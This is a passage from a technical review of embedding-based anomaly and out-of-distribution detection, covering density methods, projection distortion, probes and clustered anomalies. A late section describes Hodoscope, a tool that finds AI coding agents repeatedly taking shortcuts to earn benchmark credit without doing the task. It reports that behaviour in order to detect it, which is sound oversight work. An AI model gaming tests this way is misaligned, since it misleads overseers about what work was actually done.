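Angiulli proves that if coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the kNN distance and LOF concentrate along with the distances they use, so nearly all points get almost the same score as the dimension grows. In simulations with 1,000 points and up to 10,000 dimensions, every LOF score approached 1. The in-degree, by contrast, gave the vast majority of points nearly the most anomalous score by 100 dimensions.

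Concentration alone need not damage the ranking. In the limit that Angiulli studies, points farther from the mean still get higher kNN distances, even if the difference is tiny compared with the scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and calibrating a threshold on held-out data accounts for their range. Thin margins are still a practical danger, because if most scores lie within 2% of one another, a small drift in the data or an error in an approximate neighbour search can move many inputs across the threshold.

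Angiulli's concentration free outlier factor (CFOF) measures how long the neighbour lists must be before enough of them include a given point x. The user chooses a fraction ρ of the n points. The score of x is k′/n, where k′ is the smallest list length at which at least ρn points have x in their lists. Each point counts as its own first neighbour.

In the earlier example with fourteen points on a line, take ρn = 4. The five points in each normal class fill the first five places in one another's lists, so k′ is at most 5 for every normal point. The stray at 0.9 comes sixth in the lists of both classes, so its k′ is 6. The three far points appear early in one another's lists, but each must also appear in a fourth list, which has to belong to a normal point or the stray. There they rank 12th, 13th and 14th, and these are their k′ values. A threshold between 5 and 6 catches all four anomalies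 with no false alarms, which neither the kNN distance nor LOF did. This result depends on ρ. With ρn = 3, the far points would have a k′ of only 3 and be classed as normal, while with ρn = 6, k′ would also rise above 5 for the members of both normal classes.

Angiulli proves that CFOF scores stay spread out in any number of dimensions, unless the data have such light tails that they contain no outliers. But in high dimensions, the points farthest from the mean still get the highest scores. When the data form a single cloud with independent coordinates, CFOF therefore makes the extreme points easier to distinguish but doesn't change which points rank as most extreme. It also flags more points from larger and heavier-tailed clusters, whether or not they are OOD.

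### Density clustering before and after projection

Low density affects clustering methods more directly, because they need several points within a common radius. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, part of the documentation for the dimension-reduction library umap-learn, gives an example in which HDBSCAN is run on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The vectors are raw pixel values, not embeddings from a trained encoder, but the difficulty is the same.

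The example first reduces the 784 values to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. HDBSCAN, with a neighbour count of 10 and a minimum cluster size of 500, then puts only 17.1% of the digits into clusters and labels the other 82.9% as noise. The clusters match the true digits almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.998 on the clustered digits alone. But a detector that treated every noise point as out-of-distribution would wrongly flag about 58,000 ordinary digits.

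The example then uses UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to reduce the original 784 values to two. With the same HDBSCAN settings, 99.2% of the digits join clusters and 0.8% are noise. The index over all digits rises from 0.05 to 0.92 when noise is treated as one more group. On the clustered digits alone, it falls slightly to 0.93.

| Input to HDBSCAN | Digits labelled as noise | Index, all digits | Index, clustered digits only |
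|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dimensions from PCA | 82.9% | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 2 dimensions from UMAP | 0.8% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Herrmann and colleagues saw similar gains with DBSCAN. On their 1,000-dimensional Gaussian clusters, UMAP raised the mean index from 0.55 to 1.00, and ε no longer needed careful tuning.

MNIST contains only digits, so the fall in noise from 82.9% to 0.8% doesn't show how many out-of-distribution inputs a detector would miss, even if it looks like a hundredfold improvement in the false-alarm rate. The umap-learn documentation calls clustering after UMAP "somewhat controversial" and warns that UMAP does not fully preserve density and can split one cluster into several.

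### What the projection does to outliers

UMAP's first step explains why it might hide an isolated point. It connects each point x to its k nearest neighbours and gives the connection to y a weight of

exp(−max(0, d(x, y) − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is now the distance from x to its nearest neighbour and σ adjusts for the local spacing. For the nearest neighbour, d(x, y) equals ρ, so the weight is exp(0) = 1, however far away that neighbour is. UMAP then merges the weights a and b for the two directions into a + b − ab, which equals 1 if either of them does. In the fourteen-point example, the stray is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, while points in the dense class are 0.1 apart. Both connections get a weight of 1. The stray would keep that weight if it moved to 5.0.

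UMAP's second step arranges the points so that strongly connected ones end up close together. An outlier is therefore drawn towards its nearest neighbour as strongly as any normal point is. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by using UMAP to project two-dimensional data, with two clusters and two obvious outliers, into another two-dimensional space. The outliers ended up inside the clusters and were no longer detectable. When they added scattered noise points, these also merged into nearby clusters. Since the number of dimensions did not change, the loss came from how UMAP treats distance rather than from dimensionality reduction.

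t-SNE, an older method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, turns each point's distances into probabilities of being a neighbour. These must sum to one, so even the remotest point has to have neighbours. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing its gap from the other points by those points' diameter. They prove that for large datasets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE picture, whatever it was in the original data. An outlier at that limit would still be obvious, but in their experiments the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

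One of these experiments used 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 features each. Every fraudulent record was separable from the legitimate ones in the original space. PCA kept most of them separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate records. Bergam and colleagues also added 1,100 artificial outliers to embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles. The t-SNE plot still showed the five topics as clear clusters but absorbed the outliers into them, so a reader couldn't tell from the clusters that anything was wrong.

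PCA is safer because it applies the same linear projection to every point, so it cannot pull points towards their neighbours more in some regions than in others. But an outlier that differs from normal data only in a direction that PCA discards still lands among the normal points.

*Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) reports that UMAP separated outlier images in X-ray collections better than PCA, t-SNE and two newer methods. It produced more small satellite clusters away from the main ones than even a specially tuned t-SNE. These results need not contradict those of Herrmann and colleagues, because the outliers are of different kinds. One of the X-ray tests mixed 100 chest images into a collection of finger images. A single chest image would have only finger images as neighbours, but a hundred similar images can fill one another's neighbour lists, leaving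 few links to pull them towards the finger images.

UMAP can also create apparent outliers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) applied it to internal vectors of a LLaMA language model, after PCA had reduced them from 4,096 dimensions to 512. Some points landed far from the rest, including 137 from a single text. Outliers from two different texts nearly overlapped in the projection, although their original vectors had low cosine similarity. A detector working on this projection would have flagged them as one tight group. The cause of the outliers remained unclear, and because UMAP is partly random, another run might have produced different ones.

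Tearing is a related risk. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), applying UMAP to the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals, made the clusters more compact. But the clusters no longer corresponded to meaningful differences in the radio channel, and the paper suggests that UMAP may have torn a continuous range of conditions into pieces. Normal signals from the middle of that range could then fall next to an artificial gap.

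An operator can measure how the UMAP projection affects detection by holding out some normal inputs, adding known OOD inputs one at a time, and comparing the false-alarm and miss rates with and without the projection. If UMAP is needed only to group normal data, the OOD detector doesn't have to use its output. Herrmann and colleagues suggest running an outlier detector on the original vectors before projecting.

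## When the embedding does not separate unusual inputs

If the encoder gives an unusual input the same embedding as a normal one, DBSCAN, LOF and the kNN distance cannot distinguish them, because these methods use only the embeddings. Going back from a UMAP projection to the original embeddings does not help in this case, although it can reveal an outlier that UMAP placed in a cluster.

Suppose 30% of OOD inputs have embeddings distributed exactly like those of ID inputs, and the other 70% are perfectly separable. Whatever the clustering method and the values of ε and k, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag only 5% of the first group, so it misses at least 28.5% of all OOD inputs, and its AUROC cannot exceed 0.85.

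### Why a classifier's embedding may lack the difference

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary classifier training makes such overlap likely. Their case against measuring distances in a classifier's embedding space has five steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling the known classes apart. It gives no reward for features that only separate the known classes from everything else.
2. An OOD input can therefore match a known class in every feature the encoder extracts. Its embedding then lies among normal ones, and no distance reveals it.
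3. Even when the embedding does record the difference, only a few directions in the space may carry it. The other directions add irrelevant variation to any distance.
4. Which directions are useful depends on the OOD inputs, and the detector has never seen those.
5. A distance therefore tells the operator whether an embedding is unusual, which is a different question from whether the input came from another distribution.

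They conclude that the whole approach is misspecified and that a better scoring rule cannot repair it. The first two steps show only that overlap can happen. Networks often learn more than their task requires, so the amount of overlap has to be measured.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. On a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average dog would score only 0.13 standard deviations above the average image from the three training classes.

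Step 2 predicts that result, since the network only had to tell cats from vehicles. But step 3 could also produce a low AUROC, and a plot of two components cannot rule out a difference in the other components.

### Supervised probes as a ceiling

To test whether the embeddings distinguish ID from OOD inputs at all, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled ID or OOD and evaluated it on held-out examples. They call this supervised probe the Oracle. It cannot detect unknown inputs in practice because it needs examples of the OOD data for training, but its AUROC estimates how well any detector could do with the same embeddings.

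Li and colleagues ran the probe on four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The OOD images were textures, iNaturalist photos of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD images of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On the harder sets, even the probe could not clearly separate ID from OOD images. They count one minus the probe's AUROC as irreducible error.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear probe can only divide the space with a flat boundary. If OOD embeddings surrounded the ID embeddings on all sides, a linear probe would do no better than chance while the kNN distance worked well. A probe can also fail because it has too few examples to find the right direction in a large space. The limitation of a flat boundary seems small in practice. *MOOD*, the materials benchmark, used a small neural network as a second probe, and the network's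 AUROC differed from the linear probe's by only 0.023 on average.

### Useful directions among irrelevant ones

A probe can detect OOD inputs that a distance-based detector misses, even on the same embeddings. Suppose each coordinate of an ID embedding is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and OOD embeddings differ only by a shift of 3 in the first coordinate. A probe that uses only that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that measures distance from the centre adds up the squares of all d coordinates. The shift raises the average squared distance by 9, but the other coordinates make it vary with a standard deviation of about √(2d), so the shift becomes harder to detect as d grows.

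| Dimensions | Probe on the first coordinate | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 2,048 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

A larger reference set would not help here, because the unwanted variation is in the input being scored.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by using OOD embeddings to choose the features for Mahalanobis distance. They ran principal component analysis on ID and OOD embeddings together, then computed the distance from only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the probe. Choosing the number of components by the test result inflates the gain slightly, but with only four options it is unlikely to account for a gain of that size.

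The procedure requires OOD data, and the wrong kind of OOD data can make detection worse. On one of the vision transformers, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse. Two existing methods try to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, but they improved the vision transformers' detection of ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

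Adding a "none of these" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

### How far the argument applies to density and graph methods

Most of these experiments use Mahalanobis distance, but the overlap problem doesn't depend on that choice. If dogs have the same embeddings as cats, they also have the same neighbours, local density and graph edges. A batch of inputs provides a little more information than a single input. If 90% of a day's images fall among the cat embeddings when usually only a third do, something has changed, even though no single image stands out.

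Irrelevant directions also cause problems for DBSCAN, LOF and kNN graphs, because these methods usually start from distances over all the coordinates. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared probes with the better of kNN and Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings. For a language model trained on newsgroup posts, with posts about Mac hardware held out as OOD, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 and the better distance reached 0.57. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64.

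These were among the hardest cases. In an easier case, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as OOD, the kNN distance alone reached 0.994, so a probe could barely improve on it. Irrelevant directions harm detection less when OOD inputs differ greatly from normal ones.

kNN and Mahalanobis distance also weight directions differently. Mahalanobis distance divides each direction by the variation of ID data along it, so a small shift in a direction where normal data hardly varies counts for a lot. The plain kNN distance does no such rescaling. When Li and colleagues gradually removed the rescaling from Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50 embeddings, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. Balachandran found a similar benefit in most settings on another kind of feature, with gains of up to 0.08 in AUROC. Some of the error that Li and colleagues measured may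 therefore be specific to Mahalanobis distance. For an OOD set that differs in a low-variance direction, the rescaling would help.

Removing the rescaling also made the model fit the ID data worse, so a better density estimate can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this on a line, with ID inputs from a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model scores inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left scores larger numbers as more anomalous, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong model detects better because the OOD distribution happens to lie to the right of the ID distribution, which cannot be learned from ID data.

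Density methods can also fail when the encoder divides normal data too finely. In another of their examples, the ID data covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A density model that separates the breeds will rate ordinary dogs as far more anomalous than ordinary cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. DBSCAN with a single ε would have the same problem if the encoder gave every breed its own region.

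A gap between the probe and the detector can also come from a mistake in the reference set. Balachandran first noticed this on a benchmark of scanned documents, where memos served as the OOD class. A probe separated the memos perfectly, but the kNN distance had an AUROC of only 0.634, and another detector scored 0.326, far below chance. The model had trained on memos and the reference set still contained them, so the detectors correctly scored them as normal. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and the reference set and retrained the model, the kNN distance reached an AUROC of 0.924.

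In a controlled version with 20 pairs of tests, the two tests in each pair differed only in their reference set. The better of kNN and Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.25 and 0.78 when the reference set contained the supposed OOD class, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when it did not. Checking the reference set takes much less work than replacing the encoder, so it should come first.

### Training on a single domain

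Dogs and cats look alike, so some overlap between their embeddings is understandable. It is more surprising when a classifier of tissue slides accepts a handwritten digit as in-distribution. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, trace this failure to training data from a single domain, such as satellite images or stained tissue.

They divide an input x into class features, which determine its label, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is, and assume the two are independent. Their theorem concerns an idealised training process that minimises

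I(x; z) − β · I(z; y),

where z is the embedding, y is the class and β sets the trade-off. I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalises an embedding for storing information about the input, and the second rewards it for storing information about the class.

The proof compares all the embeddings that keep everything relevant to the class. The second term is the same for each of them, so the best one stores the least information. Every training image is a tissue slide, so knowing that an image is one does not help predict its class. Storing that fact only increases the penalty, so the optimal embedding contains no information about the domain. Training on varied data avoids this, because the differences between domains then help separate the classes.

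Real training does not compress this thoroughly, and Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover partial loss. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, it says that the error rate e satisfies

H(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where I is the information about the answer in the embedding, in bits, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). An embedding with 0.1 bits about whether an input is OOD leads to errors on at least 32% of inputs. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. The inference works in only one direction: a low error rate proves that the information is there, while a high one may mean that the detector used it badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not prove a complete loss.

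Their results on a set of colon tissue images show how much the detector matters. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to classify the tissue, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over eight collections from other domains, and 38.2% on handwritten digits. The kNN distance on the same network's embeddings had 13.2% and 26.7%, though 26.7% is still poor for telling digits from tissue. The embedding had clearly kept some domain information that softmax confidence did not capture.

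### What a pretrained encoder restores

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 11 single-domain datasets, including butterflies, playing cards and satellite images. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset as OOD inputs from the same domain, and used images from standard collections and chest X-rays as OOD inputs from other domains. One of their encoders was DINOv2, trained without labels on a large and varied set of images. The table shows FPR95 averaged over ten of the datasets.

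| Detector | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| kNN distance, DINOv2 as pretrained | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| kNN distance, DINOv2 after fine-tuning | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Domain filter, then kNN distance after fine-tuning | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the theory because they compare the same network before and after fine-tuning on a single domain. Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting new classes but much worse at detecting new domains.

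The third row combines the two versions. The domain filter is a kNN detector with k = 50 that uses the original DINOv2 embeddings. It flags an image if its kNN distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images. Images that pass go to a second detector, which uses the fine-tuned embeddings. This setup requires a second encoder and a second reference set, and the filter wrongly flags about 1% of normal inputs before they reach the second detector.

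DINOv2 might do well only because its training data resembled the OOD images. Chest X-rays offer a partial check because Yang and colleagues assume that DINOv2 had seen neither X-rays nor colon slides. With colon tissue as the normal data, kNN distance in the pretrained embedding had an FPR95 of only 0.1% on the X-rays.

The eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, shows how the filter can fail. It includes close-ups, landscapes and what appears to be a marble countertop. Such images raised the 99% threshold so much that, with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 as the second encoder, the filter followed by kNN still had an FPR95 of 52.5% on other domains. Lowering the threshold to the 98% level reduced this to 27.9%. The pretrained kNN distance alone, with its threshold at 95%, had an FPR95 of 6.6%, so the embedding separated the other domains well enough and the choice of threshold caused most of the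 errors.

No version did well on new classes from the same domain. A filter that separates tissue from other inputs, for example, can't detect a new class of tissue. For kidney tissue, the kNN distance accepted 89.3% of inputs from the held-out classes with pretrained embeddings and 92.6% with fine-tuned ResNet-50 embeddings, close to the 95% expected from random scores.

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why training an encoder without labels does not guarantee that its embedding will separate unusual inputs. The encoder is still trained on some objective, such as recognising two altered copies of the same photograph. If the features needed for that objective are independent of the features that determine the operator's classes, the ideal compressed embedding contains no information about the classes. In the paper's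 example, an encoder trained on faces with SimCLR relied little on the eyebrows and mouth, so it could not detect an unfamiliar facial expression.

For every encoder that discards information, there is some possible set of classes it cannot separate. The theorem doesn't show that an operator will care about those classes, and a large encoder may discard little that matters. But standard benchmarks can hide the problem because they usually take ID and OOD inputs from different collections, which differ in many ways besides their classes. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore proposed holding out random classes from a single dataset, which is the test used in the same-domain column above. They report that existing methods without labels fail this test when the theory predicts they will.

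Scale reduces the overlap only slowly. Li and colleagues tested twelve image models on ImageNet-OOD, and even the largest DINOv2 left more than 5% irreducible error, as measured by the probe. Some gains from pretraining also occur because the models have already seen the "unknown" classes. Detection with softmax confidence improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

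### Near-chance detection on materials models

*MOOD* tests detectors on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms connected to their neighbours and predict a property such as its refractive index. These networks output a number instead of a class, so training does not optimize their embeddings to form a cluster for each class.

The benchmark combines five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 rules for dividing the crystals, such as whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic structure. The larger group under each rule counts as ID and the smaller as OOD. Dropping groups of fewer than 50 crystals leaves 264 combinations, each run with up to three separately trained networks. All 15 detectors applied to the embeddings had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

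| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| kNN distance, average over 20 neighbours | 0.512 |
| LOF | 0.526 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest stored embedding | 0.531 |
| Linear probe | 0.543 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.542 |

The low scores do not seem to come from these particular rules for dividing the crystals. On two of the tasks, kNN and Mahalanobis distance also scored within about 0.05 of chance under three other rules.

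*MOOD* sorts the failures by how well a linear probe performs. A task has an encoder bottleneck if the probe's mean AUROC is below 0.55, which suggests that the embedding does not capture the difference between normal and unusual inputs. It has a method bottleneck if the probe reaches at least 0.55 and beats the average detector by at least 0.05. All other tasks are classed as mixed.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average detector | Best detector (cosine) | Bottleneck |
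|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

The method label depends on comparing the probe with the average detector. Cosine similarity trails the probe by only 0.031 and 0.040 on the first two tasks, so both tasks' method labels would change to "mixed" under a stricter definition that uses the best detector instead. The encoder labels would stay the same because they depend only on the probe.

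Averages over a task also hide large differences between settings. *MOOD* checked each probe by shuffling the ID and OOD labels 100 times and retraining it. The probe clearly beat its shuffled versions in only 16 of 56 refractive-index settings and 16 of 60 shear-modulus settings. In some of these it scored close to 1.0, mostly when the rule separated oxides or halides from other crystals. In the remaining 84 settings, the probes found little or nothing that a better detector could extract, even though the task as a whole carries the method label.

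The split may have a physical explanation. A crystal's refractive index depends strongly on its elements, so a network that predicts it has to encode them. Its bulk modulus, or resistance to uniform compression, depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, which a network can represent without encoding the elements separately. *MOOD* supports this explanation by comparing the crystals' chemical composition without using the networks. On the three encoder-bottlenecked tasks, probes stayed near chance even when the ID and OOD crystals differed substantially in composition.

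The evidence is weakest for vibration frequency, where each test set has only 98 crystals on average and a probe could miss a real difference. The test sets for the other two encoder-bottlenecked tasks have more than 700 on average. Running the same probes on untrained networks would show whether training or the network design removes the information.

Some of the groups labelled OOD may not be unusual. Highly symmetric crystals tend to lie near the centre of the training data, and in several settings their average composition was closer to the ID average than that of a random ID sample. A detector that accepts them as ID is arguably correct. The same may hold for many of the perovskite splits, because that dataset contains only one family of crystals.

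Prediction error is another way to judge whether a shift matters. The networks had larger errors on OOD than on ID crystals in only 153 of the 264 settings. Within those 153, a doubling of the ratio of OOD to ID error went with an AUROC about 0.17 higher for cosine similarity, 0.14 for LOF and 0.09 for the kNN distance. The relationship is loose, explaining 43%, 36% and 20% of the variation in AUROC. Computing the ratio also requires labelled OOD data, so an operator cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work.

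The detectors were more useful for avoiding errors than expected from their AUROC. *MOOD* measured how much the average error fell when the system declined to predict for the crystals with the highest anomaly scores. On a scale where declining at random scores 0 and declining the worst predictions first scores 1, the kNN distance averaged 0.36 and LOF 0.35.

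## Anomalies that form dense groups

An unusual input can lie far from all normal data and still go undetected if similar unusual inputs lie close to it. A faulty camera may produce the same corrupted image a hundred times, or a ring of fraudsters may open many near-identical accounts. Each embedding then has many close neighbours, which DBSCAN, LOF and the kNN distance all treat as a sign that a point is normal.

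### How many copies it takes

Anomalies mask one another once their group reaches a size set by the method's parameters. Suppose m anomalies lie within ε of one another and far from everything else. DBSCAN makes them a cluster once m reaches minPts, as it did when a fourth point at 5.3 joined the three near 5. HDBSCAN* can do the same once m reaches the minimum cluster size. The kNN distance becomes small once m exceeds k, because each member's k nearest neighbours are then all inside the group. Thirty copies of an image therefore get low scores at k = 10 and high ones at k = 50. The same effect explains why GLOSH's precision on clumps rose sharply when minPts exceeded the clump size.

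The anomalies can only mask one another if they are among the points that the detector clusters or searches. The danger therefore lies in a reference set that already contains the group, or in a system that re-clusters its incoming inputs. (OOD inputs in the calibration data do a different kind of harm, by raising the threshold.)

*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of 30 anomaly detectors on 57 datasets, measured the effect by repeating every anomaly up to six times. With six repetitions, the AUROC of detectors that use no labels fell by a median of 16.4%, while that of fully supervised detectors barely changed. The benchmark split the data into training and test sets before duplicating the anomalies, so duplication put no copies of test anomalies in the training set. The drop presumably came from similar anomalies in the training set, which had become six times as dense.

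Detectors also differ in how well they find clustered anomalies. In *ADBench*, LOF ranked best on local anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) also found that LOF tends to miss some members of a distant group that the kNN distance catches, as happened with the far group in the fourteen-point example. *Outlyingness Scores with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2025) describes a graph-based score that works on single outliers but has little resistance to masking. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), methods based on projections or variance find clustered anomalies more reliably. These methods don't depend on how many neighbours a point has.

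The obvious remedy is to raise minPts, k or the minimum cluster size above the size of any likely group of anomalies. But a small group of anomalies and a small normal class look the same to a rule about size. Take a reference set of 10,000 embeddings, nearly all in large classes. It also contains three rare but legitimate classes with 15, 40 and 80 members, and three groups of anomalies with 12, 30 and 60. If every small group is compact and well separated, DBSCAN gives these results:

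| minPts | Anomalies flagged, of 102 | Members of rare classes flagged, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 50 | 42 | 55 |
| 100 | 102 | 135 |

At each setting in the table that catches any anomalies, more than half of these alarms are false. The actual number of false alarms is higher still, because raising minPts at a fixed ε also turns some outlying members of the large classes into noise. Some values in between do better. With minPts = 14, DBSCAN flags the 12 anomalies and no member of a rare class, and with minPts = 70 it flags all 102 anomalies and 55 members of rare classes. But an operator who doesn't know the sizes of the groups can't pick these values. Because the two kinds of group overlap in size, no value catches every anomaly without false alarms, and separating them takes information other than size.

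*ADBench* found that on clustered anomalies, detectors given some labelled examples beat the best detector without labels, because a few examples represent the whole group. Labels helped much less on local anomalies, which differ from one another. Because members of a cluster are similar, an operator can also inspect just two or three from each small cluster. In the example above, that means inspecting six groups instead of 237 separate inputs.

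### Measuring the isolation of a whole group

A detector can also use distance, provided it measures it from the group as a whole and not from each member. *McCatch* (Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos, 2024) counts how many points lie within a growing radius of each point. For one of thirty near-identical network attacks, the count climbs quickly to 30 and then stays there until the radius reaches ordinary traffic. The height of this plateau gives the size of the group, and its length gives roughly the distance from the group to the nearest point outside it. McCatch flags a point if either this distance or the distance to its own nearest neighbour exceeds a cutoff derived from the data.

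McCatch ignores any group containing more than 10% of the dataset because it assumes that such a large group is normal. For other groups, the anomaly score rises with distance from the normal points and falls with group size. In about three minutes, McCatch found a group of 30 confirmed denial-of-service attacks in logs of 222,000 network connections.

The method had the best average rank among 12 detectors, mainly because it did best on datasets known to contain such groups. On other vector data it roughly tied with its competitors. The comparison somewhat disadvantages LOF and the in-degree score, which ran only with k = 1, 5 and 10, too few neighbours to expose a group of 30. The real datasets also had an intrinsic dimension of at most 8, so the results may not carry over to embeddings whose distances concentrate. The method can also flag rare legitimate classes, since they too are small,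 distant groups. In the collection of 10,000, the cap would be 1,000 points, so all three rare classes could be flagged, and the one with 15 members would rank above an equally distant group of 30 anomalies.

Some fraud detectors treat clusters as suspicious rather than normal. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system that looks for accounts working together on a payment platform. The system merges accounts that share a verified identifier, such as a bank card or phone number, which reduces 25 million nodes to 7.7 million. It links the merged accounts by weaker evidence, such as a shared device, then embeds the resulting graph and runs HDBSCAN. The clusters are the suspected fraud rings, and noise points are accounts that seem to belong to no ring. This approach doubled the detector's coverage compared with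 using verified identifiers alone. Clusters are suspicious here because honest customers have little reason to share devices with dozens of strangers, whereas ordinary food photographs also form clusters.

### Comparing the densities of two groups

Unwanted behaviour by AI agents can form dense groups too. An agent is a language model that works through a task in a series of actions, such as reading a file or running a test. A model that finds a way to earn credit without doing the task may use it in many runs. The behaviour is then common among that model's actions, so a search for rare actions will miss it.

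Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look instead for actions that are over-represented in one group of runs. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different versions of a task. A language model first summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details of the particular project, so that two searches in different projects get similar summaries. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE reduces these to a point on a two-dimensional map. Hodoscope then estimates the density f of each group's actions at every position p, by placing a bell curve on every action, and computes

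Δ(p) = f_target(p) − average of f_other(p) over the other groups.

Suppose 5% of the target group's actions fall in one small region, compared with 0.1% of the other groups' actions. The difference of 4.9 percentage points makes the region stand out. Routine actions that make up 20% of every group give a difference of zero. A single odd action in an otherwise empty region might make up 0.1% of the target group's actions and none of the other groups', a difference of only 0.1 points, but a search for sparse points would rank it first.

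Reviewers can explore the map or follow a suggested order. The order favours actions with a large difference that also lie far from those already listed, so reviewers don't keep seeing the same behaviour. In one test, 79 of a coding model's 4,006 actions (2.0%) were shortcuts that formed a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues found this cluster and the problems in their other tests in under ten minutes each, after opening at most 12 actions per problem. They also used the map to find an unreported flaw in the benchmark Commit0. When the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

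They also tried HDBSCAN as an outlier detector on the same maps. They fitted it to the other groups' actions, ran approximate_predict on the target group's actions, and ranked those from weakest to strongest cluster membership. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would open to reach the first unwanted one, including that one. An action counted as unwanted if it matched a fixed rule. For the coding model, this rule was broader than the visible cluster and matched 132 of the 4,006 actions.

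| Test | Unwanted actions in the target group | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 163 of 940 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 297 of 26,375 | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| Coding model on SWE-bench | 132 of 4,006 | 3 | 87 | 29 |

HDBSCAN beat random review on the first two tests but took three times as long on the third. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 45. These are its best figures, because Zhong and colleagues used the true labels to choose the minimum cluster size for each test. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, so an operator without labels would have been unlikely to guess them.

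According to Zhong and colleagues, the HDBSCAN ranking fails here because it does not use the density of the target group. It finds actions that fall outside the other groups' clusters, but it can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern that the target group repeats. If the target group contains many harmless oddities, they fill the top of the list.

Tests of Hodoscope's components support this explanation, but comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench and almost none on the other two. Using only the target group's own density, with no comparison, reached the first unwanted action at ranks 1, 62 and 4. Spreading the review across the map without regard to density reached it at ranks 11, 149 and 40, later than random order in every test.

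The comparison may still understate HDBSCAN's performance. It ran on t-SNE maps, which tend to place isolated points among the others, and it might have ranked actions better on the original embeddings. Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and its signal fades when all the groups take the same shortcut. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two runs may never form a cluster. Many differences between groups are harmless, such as one model's preference for a particular way of debugging, so a person has to judge what each cluster means.

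### Clusters of poisoned training data

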